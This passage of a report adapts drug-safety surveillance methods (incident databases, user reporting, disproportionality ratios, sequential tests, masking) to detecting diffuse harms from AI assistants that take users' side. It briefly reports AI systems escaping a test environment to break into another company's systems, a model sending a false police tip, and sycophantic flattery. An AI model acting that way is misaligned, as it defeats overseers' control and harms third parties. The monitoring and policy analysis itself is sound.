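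It is reasonable to assume a low chance of attribution. The woman who stopped calling her sister made that decision herself, and she remembers the forgotten birthday much better than the assistant's reply. She may have asked the assistant about the quarrel once, two years earlier. Hardly anyone in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues noticed the chatbot's choice of words, even minutes after talking to it. The 0.5 for noticing may also be too high, since some people will come to see the silence as a healthy boundary and stop counting it as a harm.

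Publicity would raise the chance of attribution, but it would also bring in mistaken reports. Suppose newspapers start saying that chatbots are breaking up families, and the chance of attribution rises tenfold, to 0.2. The 10,000 rifts then produce 50 reports. Suppose another million users have rifts that the assistant did not cause. If half of them notice the harm, 1% of those who notice it wrongly blame the assistant, and 5% of those who blame it file a report, that adds 250 mistaken reports. Someone reading all 300 would have no obvious way to tell which 50 were correct.

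Reports would also be hard to code consistently. Drug regulators have an agreed term for a broken wrist, but there isn't one for "my brother and I don't speak any more and I think the chatbot made it worse". One clerk might file this under emotional distress and another might file a similar report under bad advice, so the two wouldn't be counted together. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no standards exist for AI incidents in general, and expect efforts at transparency to be unreliable until they do.

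### Databases of AI incidents

The best-known collection of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors choose which submissions to publish. Its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. One entry that month was about an AI note-taking tool that wrongly recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. Another was about a Florida man whom police accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour.

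The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger one called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses language models to find incidents in international news and has catalogued more than 17,000, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

Both collections consist largely of incidents that journalists found newsworthy. They cover wrongful arrests and deepfake scandals reasonably well, but journalists don't report that two sisters have stopped speaking to each other. Even for newsworthy harms, the entries often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repetition, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Wei and Heim compared AI with nine industries that have well-established incident reporting and found that eight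 have other reporting systems besides independent databases of this kind.

In one area, self-driving cars, we can check how well press-based counts track real events. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total distance driven every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025.

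The two monthly counts were only weakly related. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the counts was 0.12, which means that one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's press-based counts by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which chance could explain.

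Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once from the press-based counts and once from the official ones. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

This comparison makes the database look a little worse than it is. The state's figures include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, while the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising. Counts of serious crashes in California alone might agree better. Abraham and colleagues also show that a person who knows the industry can learn more from reading the entries than from a statistical model of their counts. But the monthly counts were almost useless for judging whether collisions were becoming more common.

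A good measure of exposure, such as the mileage records, makes incident counts more informative. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more and more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Nobody records the use of deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. For an assistant that takes the user's side, the developer's count of conversations in which it does so could serve as the measure of exposure.

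Reporting can work much better than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator, whose database combines reports from at least ten other systems with those from its main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. But these collisions are especially easy to report because, unlike rifts, they happen at a known moment, rarely leave doubt about the cause, and usually occur where professionals with a routine for reporting are present.

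### Collecting reports from users

Journalists will miss most small harms, so an obvious alternative is to ask the people affected. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose doing this for AI systems in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, with the US vaccine database VAERS as one of their models. People would report specific experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

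The proposal differs from a complaints desk because it combines the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must answer the customer. Thousands of complaints may be settled this way without anyone asking what they have in common. VAERS staff instead look for events that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. When doctors began to see inflammation of the heart after COVID-19 vaccination, it was first discussed as a general risk. Later analysis of the VAERS reports showed that it mainly affected younger men. Dai and others have designed a statistical method for finding such subgroups as the reports come in.

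A developer that runs the reporting system knows when it changed the model and how many people use it, and can fix a problem directly, but it can also ignore what it finds. A regulator or charity is more independent and could apply public or legal pressure, but it would know little beyond the reports themselves and wouldn't know how many people were exposed. A hospital or school that uses an AI product falls between the two. It can't alter the model, but it can tell its staff how to use it and complain to the supplier with some force.

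Dai and colleagues would let people other than users report, including users' friends and relatives. This would help in the side-taking example, because the other sister in the quarrel could report too. She may be more likely than the user to suspect the assistant, especially if she has received a message that doesn't sound like her sister. But she would need to know that an assistant was involved, and she couldn't supply the conversation.

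Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has tried something similar with YouTube's recommendation system. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers installed its browser extension RegretsReporter and used it to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the regretted videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

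Asking people what they regret is a promising way to detect harm from norms, because they don't have to prove an injury or fit it into a medical category. The volunteers, however, regretted a video within minutes and could see where it had come from. Regret over a lost friendship may take years, and by then the person has long forgotten the conversation that contributed to it.

Without a formal scheme, people complain on social media. In the GPT-4o episode, these complaints helped OpenAI to recognise its mistake within days. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because the flattery affected nearly everyone and a screenshot of it was funny or alarming enough to share. They contrast it with Reddit accounts from about the same time of people who had developed severe delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These long personal stories reached a wider public mainly through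 magazine articles. A slow change in how people treat their relatives would be even harder to show in a screenshot.

Researchers can search social media systematically instead of waiting for something to go viral. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to examine 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it identified 575,000 as describing harm from AI. The model then summarised these posts and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and a post could belong to more than one category. The largest category was frustration with products, with 45% of the posts, followed by false or inaccurate output with 16% and psychological distress with 14%.

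The method found harms that expert lists had overlooked, such as grief when a company withdraws or alters a companion chatbot. It is worse at finding social harms. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with a well-known expert list of 24 kinds of AI risk and found 13 fully covered, 8 partly covered and 3 missing. The missing risks were abstract and societal, such as the concentration of power, which people rarely post about as a personal experience. The categories also don't include damaged relationships, so any posts about quarrels would be scattered among the others.

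The filter also makes more mistakes than its headline scores suggest. Two researchers tested it by reading 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had discarded. Of the kept posts, 35 described harm from AI, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept in total may be irrelevant. The published scores imply that only one of the 50 discarded posts described such harm, which means the filter found 97% of the relevant posts in the sample (a recall of 0.97). But in the full collection, it discarded about nine posts for every one it kept. If 1 in 50 of those discarded posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was closer to 0.8, though one error in the sample is too few to estimate this reliably.

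Rowe and colleagues describe the posts as partial and noisy traces of harm, which seems right. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the general population. The number of posts about AI harm rose over the 18 months, but so did the use of AI, and Reddit has no record of who was exposed. The method is probably most useful for suggesting possible harms to study properly.

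### What developers must report by law

Some AI reports are compulsory, but only for developers and only for serious events. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the main laws. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code's deadlines in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

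| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
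| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's and much the same definition. No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when a model escapes its controls. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim, but the companies are only required to pass on illegal content to the government.

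The rift between the two sisters probably would not qualify as a serious incident in the EU, where the term covers incidents that lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. EU law protects family life as a fundamental right, but the woman chose freely to stop calling, and it is hard to see who has breached a legal obligation. The EU duty would not apply even if 10,000 families stopped meeting at Christmas, though it might well apply if an assistant's advice contributed to a suicide.

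The American definitions are narrower. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is roughly death or injury after someone tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. SB 53 and New York's law would both exclude an assistant that gives one-sided advice about a birthday, because the assistant is under control and working as its developer intended.

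The lawmakers had other dangers in mind, but the law still falls short of what California's own advisers had suggested. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse event reporting to monitor the effects of AI after release, and argued that understanding the harms that arise in practice was becoming more important. The duty the state then imposed covers only the most extreme of these harms.

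The thresholds have proved high even for the dangers lawmakers had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

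Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover it, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

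The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers' own announcements. It also objects that the EU does not require independent investigations or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

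GovAI recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to trace an AI agent's actions to their source
- specify which data developers must keep
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and check that they do

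These changes would probably have helped with the Hugging Face incident. They would help much less with a harm that builds up over millions of ordinary conversations, because each proposal still starts from an identifiable event. The rule on keeping data is the most likely to help. If developers had to keep records of how their models' default behaviour changed, researchers who suspected a social harm years later could at least establish what people had been exposed to, and when.

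The recommendation on legal protection addresses a conflict that drug regulators also face. People report more candidly when the report can't hurt them, but the public wants someone held accountable for the harm. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because fines discourage voluntary reports. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Employees could report some of what companies don't, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks that don't protect whistleblowers.

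US federal agencies have begun to ask for reports of near misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance, issued in October 2026, that invites developers to tell the government when an AI agent nearly escapes its operator's controls. Hoefer also recounts how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The company took about two months to notice a single act by its own model, even though the act had a definite date and a recipient who could have complained.

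A minor provision in the EU's code of practice may be the most useful one already in place for the side-taking assistant. Companies that sign the code must give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents, and must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases. The provision is meant for serious incidents, but a developer could use the same channel to collect reports of regretted advice and lost friendships, and could publish the totals alongside the number of relevant conversations.

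## Finding a pattern in the reports

A regulator that receives almost two million reports a year can't find new harms by reading them one at a time, so its staff use computers to look for events that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. Ideally they would compare rates of harm, but they rarely know how many people took each drug, and most harms go unreported. Instead, they compare the reports on one drug with the reports on all other drugs in the database, a method called disproportionality analysis. If 2.5% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, and only 0.5% of the reports on all other drugs do, someone should look into that drug.

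### The two-by-two table

For any drug and any event, the reports in a database fall into four groups. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 25 | b = 975 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 495 | d = 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 520 | 99,480 | 100,000 |

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the measures that analysts most often calculate from such a table.

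The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.025 / 0.005 = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (25 / 975) / (495 / 98,505) ≈ 5.1

The two are close whenever the event appears in only a small share of reports.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Here 520 of 100,000 reports name the event, so 1,000 reports on an average drug should include 5.2 that do. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so it is 0 when they match and rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. For 25 observed reports against 5.2 expected, the IC is about 2.3, or 2.2 after a standard adjustment for small counts.

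Analysts usually flag a drug-event pair if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the conventional 5% significance level. In the example it is about 73, so the pair easily passes. Another common rule requires the lower end of the ROR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. Here the interval runs from 3.4 to 7.7.

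A flag is only the start of an investigation. Someone has to check whether the drug's official product information already lists the reaction, and then read the reports for timing, medical history and other possible causes. Outside researchers often can't review the reports this way, because the public copies of the FDA's database leave out the written accounts.

### What to do about small counts

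The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when the counts are small. Suppose a rarely used drug has one report of an event and an expected count of 0.01. The ratio is 100, but the event could have happened to that one patient by chance. A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of kinds of event will contain many drug-event pairs like this.

Requiring at least three cases removes the worst of the inflated ratios. A more refined remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls every ratio towards 1, most strongly where there is least evidence. The simplest version, used for the IC, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count. The ratio of 100 then becomes 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3. The ratio for the 25 reports in the table becomes 25.5 / 5.7, so it falls only from 4.8 to 4.5.

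The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which the FDA uses for vaccine reports, bases the amount of shrinkage on the database itself. A program works out how the ratios of observed to expected counts vary across all the pairs, most of which are unremarkable, then combines this general pattern with the evidence on each pair. The general pattern dominates when a pair has only one report, which keeps the estimate low, but the pair's own reports dominate when there are 200. Analysts usually flag a pair only if the lower end of the estimate's 90% interval, called EB05, is at least 2.

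Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also delays real ones, because a new harm has few reports at first.

### How often the flags are right

To test a rule, researchers need a reference set, which is a list of drug-event pairs they already know to be linked or unlinked. Sensitivity is the share of linked pairs that the rule flags. Specificity is the share of unlinked pairs that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged pairs that are linked.

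Researchers have compared 15 rules in this way, for 220 products and in seven databases run by companies and national and international agencies. No rule was best everywhere. The choice of threshold greatly affected a rule's performance, but the choice between PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM hardly changed what a rule could achieve. A regulator could therefore reasonably choose the measure that is easiest to explain and focus on deciding how many false alarms it has the resources to investigate.

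Precision also fell the longer a product had been on the market. This makes delayed harms harder to pick out, because if a reaction takes ten years to appear, a larger proportion of flags will be false by then.

*Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* (Kürzinger, Schück and colleagues, 2018) tried the same rules on messages from patients' forums, which are more like what people post about AI than doctors' reports are. The study covered insulin glargine, the sleeping pill zolpidem and the multiple sclerosis drug teriflunomide, and checked whether pairs flagged in the forums were also flagged in VigiBase, the WHO's database. These are some of the results for the 422 pairs that appeared in both sources.

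| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB05 at least 2 | 29% | 96% | 63% |
| PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, 3 cases | 32% | 94% | 68% |
| EBGM at least 2 | 48% | 89% | 63% |
| Fisher's exact test, p at most 0.05 | 51% | 86% | 68% |

The rules that caught more of VigiBase's flags also raised more false alarms. Kürzinger and colleagues judged the rules against those flags, but a flag in VigiBase may itself be wrong.

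Of the 59 flags that the PRR rule found in both the forums and VigiBase, 15 appeared in the forums first and 41 appeared there later. The early ones included complaints such as stress and hunger, while VigiBase tended to be ahead on serious events that had probably sent people to a doctor. This is mildly encouraging for detecting social harms, since people seldom take those to a doctor either.

Precision would be much lower in a search for unknown harms, because most of the drug-reaction pairs searched would not be real reactions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are real. A rule with the PRR rule's sensitivity of 32% and specificity of 94% would flag 32 of the real reactions and 594 of the other 9,900 pairs, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. That is tolerable if trained staff read the reports behind each flag, but publishing the flags as findings would be dangerous.

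### Mistaking a ratio for a risk

Researchers increasingly publish disproportionality ratios as findings, because the FDA's data are free to download and the calculations are easy. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many papers contain "spin", presenting a ratio as proof that a drug causes an event, as an estimate of how often it does, or as a ranking of drugs by safety. Regulators take no notice of most of these papers, and later research doesn't corroborate them.

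A PRR of 5 does not mean that people who take the drug are five times as likely to suffer the event. In the earlier example, the drug had 1,000 reports, including 25 of liver failure. If a newspaper article about rashes prompts another 1,000 people to report a rash, liver failure falls from 2.5% of the drug's reports to 1.25%, and the PRR falls from 5 to 2.5 even though the risk of liver failure hasn't changed.

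Some evidence links the ratios to risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 drug reactions in which disproportionality was significantly correlated with the relative risk in observational studies. But European regulators already had enough evidence to act on all 15, so the comparison can't show what a high ratio means when nobody yet knows whether the drug causes the reaction.

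Recent papers still make this mistake. *An Updated 16-Year Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Safety Profiles* (Rusu, Stroia and Cherecheș, 2026) compared three related antibiotics and concluded that the statistically significant ratios confirmed a distinct risk profile for each. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ranked hormone drugs for prostate cancer by their RORs for heart problems, partly to help doctors choose between them. Degarelix had the highest ROR for heart failure, at 7.7. If doctors prefer degarelix for men who already have heart trouble, that alone could explain its high ratio. This is an example of confounding, which the next section discusses.

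READUS-PV, a guideline published in 2024, is meant to improve how disproportionality analyses are reported. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist of 14 items for articles, with four more for abstracts. The checklist covers how to describe an analysis, but not how to carry one out. Wang and colleagues state that they followed the guideline strictly, and they still ranked drugs by their ratios. A commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative, because nobody has tested it on real cases.

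Ranking AI assistants in the same way, using a large database of complaints, could be badly misleading. Suppose programmers are the main users of one assistant and lonely people are the main users of another. Complaints about the first will mostly concern faulty code, so damaged relationships will make up a much larger share of complaints about the second, even if both give identical advice about quarrels.

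### Testing while the reports arrive

Regulators want to detect harms as soon as possible, so they test the data repeatedly as it accumulates. Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for this. If an analyst tests growing data 20 times, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests increases.

Sequential tests solve this by setting a stricter threshold that takes account of all the looks. Arnaud et al. (2017), in *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare*, list them among the main approaches to searching health records for new harms. The best known in vaccine safety is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and others published in 2011. At each look, the analyst compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected without any added risk, μ. If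 c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

Suppose there have been 12 seizures among vaccinated children when 4 were expected. The statistic is 12 × ln 3 − 8, or about 5.2, which means that a count of 12 is about 180 times as probable if the vaccine triples the risk as it would be if the risk were unchanged. Tripling is the increase that best fits the data. The test is called "maximised" because it uses the best-fitting increase, so nobody has to guess the size of the risk beforehand. Before monitoring starts, statisticians choose a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at, say, 5%.

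MaxSPRT needs a reliable expected count. Health records can supply one for a vaccine because they show who received it and how common seizures normally are. But nobody knows how many rifts to expect among people who received advice from an AI assistant.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a sequential test that needs less information. It looks for groups of people who file more than their share of the reports on a single system. The administrator needs to know each group's share of the system's users, but not how common the harm normally is.

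A group can be overrepresented among the reports because its members suffer more harm or because they are readier to report. In symbols,

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its risk of harm divided by the average risk for all users. Its relative reporting is the number of reports it files per harm, divided by the average for all users. Suppose a group files at least 1.75 times as many reports as its share of users would predict, and no group's relative reporting exceeds 1.25. The group's relative risk must then be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

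In one version of the test, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The administrator sets the odds so that the stake doesn't grow on average unless the group files more than a chosen multiple of its share of reports. A group whose stake becomes very large is therefore probably above that multiple. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the administrator flags a group when its stake reaches 290.

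Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and the chosen multiple is 2. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 1.8 when a report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet gains nothing on average. If half of the reports come from the group, the stake typically reaches 290 after about 31 reports.

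Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports of heart inflammation, or myocarditis, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used three versions of a test to check 29 groups defined by age and sex. At the lowest threshold, which required a group to have more than twice its expected share of reports, the three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, on dates from 22 February to 28 March 2021. At a threshold of three times the expected share, they needed between 70 and 111 reports, and the slowest would have flagged the group on 20 April, still before the studies that singled out young men.

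The researchers had an easier task than regulators did, because they had chosen myocarditis in advance. They suggest that the case studies doctors published in early 2021 might have led an administrator to the same choice. Without such a clue, the administrator would have to test many kinds of event at once, which would require surprisingly few extra reports. With 1,000 kinds of event instead of one, the stake in the illustration would have to reach 290,000, which would take about 69 reports instead of 31. The larger problem in practice is that the search would also turn up many groups that file more reports for reasons unrelated to harm.

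The order of the reports also helped. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the most cautious version flagged a group by the hundredth report in only about 20 of the shuffles.

A second experiment, with simulated complaints about refused mortgages, shows how easily the assumption about reporting can fail. The researchers knew every applicant's real outcome and tried three patterns of who complains. The group most inclined to over-report did so by a factor of 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7, depending on the pattern, so a limit of 1.25 would have been too low in all three. If the true limit is 2.7, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of the reports could have a relative risk as low as 0.65, which is below average. Raising the threshold protects against this but takes far more reports. The betting version needed an average of 400 to 640 complaints when the threshold was 1.2 times a group's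 expected share, and 4,600 to 16,400 when it was 1.8 times.

For assistants that take the user's side, a test like this might show, for example, that teenagers report lost friendships disproportionately often. It cannot detect a harm that affects all users equally. To find that, an analyst has to compare the system with something else.

### How one product can hide another's harm

The reports a drug is compared with can hide its side effects, which is called masking. Cancer chemotherapy makes so many people vomit that it raises the share of vomiting reports in the whole database, so a milder drug that also causes vomiting may look normal. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* discusses leaving chemotherapy out of the comparison to fix this. But changing the comparison changes which drug-reaction pairs get flagged, and some narrower comparisons have missed more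 real reactions.

Masking is usually a minor problem for drugs because the databases contain so many unrelated products. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) found in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* that significant masking was rare in large databases and mostly affected events that people seldom report. But when they removed each event's main masking product from Europe's database, 974 new flags appeared, some of them for genuine reactions.

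When a few products account for most of the reports of an event, they can severely lower the reporting odds ratios (RORs) of other drugs. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) examined reports of bone death outside the jaw. Bone-strengthening drugs and an HIV drug involved in lawsuits featured in 58% of the cases. The study also checked 34 drugs chosen because they should have no link to the condition, so their RORs should have been about 1. The median was 0.16, as if these drugs protected against the condition. Removing the reports on the bone and HIV drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing those on steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

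The COVID-19 vaccines caused masking on a larger scale because they drew so many reports. In Europe's database, reports of heavy menstrual bleeding after vaccination hid a signal for the same event with caplacizumab, a drug for a rare clotting disorder. The lower bound of the confidence interval for caplacizumab's ROR was 0.98 with the vaccine reports included, just under the threshold of 1, and 3.47 without them.

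The vaccines could also mask each other's harms. If two vaccines cause the same reaction and together supply most of the reports, each makes the reaction look normal for the other. Harpaz et al. found that masking, though rare across all possible pairs, was much more likely for COVID-19 vaccines, and that better methods could partly correct it. According to an internal FDA email of 2 February 2021, the weekly search of VAERS had produced no alerts for either of the vaccines then authorised. This may only be because it was still early and there were few reports of any particular event.

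In October 2023, an FDA official explained the problem in an email, which Wiseman (2026) reproduces in *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The official wrote that scores could be driven towards the null if both mRNA vaccines were associated with the same event. Staff had discussed a new tool to correct for this, but were reluctant to rely on a possibly unvalidated method for vaccines under emergency authorisation.

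Masking has become a political dispute. In *Chairman Johnson Opening Statement*, Johnson (2026), the subcommittee's chairman, cites an analysis that an FDA scientist sent to senior officials in March 2021, which found "49 examples of extreme masking". He accuses officials of ignoring overwhelming evidence of harm. The email shows that the agency knew its method could miss a harm that the vaccines shared. But a masked flag is no better evidence than an ordinary one, and most ordinary flags turn out to be wrong. The FDA's caution about an untested method was understandable, though the agency could have run the new analysis alongside the old one and investigated the differences.

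### When every system shares the norm

The same thing would happen to a much greater degree in a database of complaints about AI systems. A drug database includes thousands of drugs that work differently from an unusual new one, but only a few AI assistants are widely used. Their developers train them in similar ways, so a norm that one assistant follows is likely to be shared by most of them.

Where an assistant's norm is unusual, the method could work with very few reports. In the last section's illustration, 10,000 rifts between relatives led to only 5 reports. Suppose that a database holds 50,000 reports on the assistant, including those 5, and 450,000 reports on systems without the norm, 9 of which describe a rift. The PRR is 5 and chi-squared is about 7.6, so the pair passes the usual threshold. (This assumes that staff have coded all 14 reports in the same way.)

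Now suppose that some of the other systems have the same norm. Let s be the share of reports that describe a rift for systems without the norm, and let R be the true ratio, so that the share is R × s for systems with it. If a fraction f of the comparison reports concerns systems with the norm, the share of rifts in the comparison is

(1 − f) × s + f × R × s

Dividing the assistant's own share, R × s, by this gives the ratio that an analyst would measure:

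measured ratio = R / (1 − f + fR)

| Fraction of comparison reports on systems with the norm | Measured ratio if R = 5 | Measured ratio if R = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.375 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a true ratio of 5, the measured ratio drops below the usual threshold of 2 once f exceeds 0.375. When every system has the norm, the measured ratio is 1, so the assistant doesn't stand out from the others.

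A more harmful norm is hardly easier to detect, because the measured ratio stays below 1/f however large R is. Once half of the comparison reports concern systems with the norm, the PRR can't reach 2, however great the harm. Collecting more reports doesn't help either, because it makes the measured ratio more precise without bringing it closer to R.

The fraction f is a share of reports, not of systems. If one popular assistant has the norm and accounts for 60% of the comparison reports, f is at least 0.6, even if twenty smaller systems lack the norm. For the norm of taking the user's side, f is probably already close to 1, given how common Cheng and colleagues found the habit among leading models.

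The measured ratio also falls as a norm spreads. Suppose f rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over five years because competitors copy a popular assistant. With R at 5, the measured ratio for the original assistant falls from 3.6 to 1.1. An official watching only the ratio would conclude that the problem was going away, even though far more people were exposed to the norm.

Disproportionality analysis could still detect a system that is much worse than its rivals. It might have flagged the GPT-4o update of April 2025, though users noticed that update's flattery within days without it.

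To detect a norm that all the assistants share, an analyst needs reports about something else for comparison, perhaps other sources of advice such as helplines or advice columns. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* made a similar comparison for attention deficit disorder drugs. It first compared the drugs only with one another, and methylphenidate accounted for just over half of those reports. To check whether this was hiding methylphenidate's side effects, it then compared the drug with all the drugs in the FDA's reports on children. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so its large share of the first set of reports was probably not hiding one. The equivalent check for AI is harder, because people don't report an unhelpful advice column to the same database as a chatbot, or as readily.

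Researchers could also compare an assistant's reports with those from before it adopted the norm. This doesn't require finding a rival without the norm, but a change in reporting habits could distort the comparison. It also requires earlier reports that someone collected and coded, which hardly anyone did for norms that are already widespread, such as taking the user's side. For norms that haven't spread yet, researchers still have time to start collecting and coding reports.

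## Telling a cause from a coincidence

When people report an event unusually often with a drug, the drug may have caused it, or it may have happened anyway. Investigators can sometimes tell which from one patient's history, but they usually have to compare people who took the drug with people who didn't. A badly chosen comparison can make a harmless drug look dangerous or a dangerous one look protective.

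### Judging a single case

Reviewers of a single case first check the timing, because a drug can't cause a rash that began before the patient took it. They then ask whether the reaction cleared when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge). If a man who feels dizzy while taking blood-pressure tablets stops taking them and the dizziness clears within two days, the tablets may be the cause, though dizziness often clears by itself. If it returns every time he restarts them, coincidence becomes hard to believe. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose after a serious reaction, because the second reaction could be worse.

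Many drug safety centres record their verdict in the categories of the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs can't explain the event | Plausible response to stopping; event returns on restarting, if that test is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable response to stopping; no restart needed |
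| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs provide plausible explanations | Not required |

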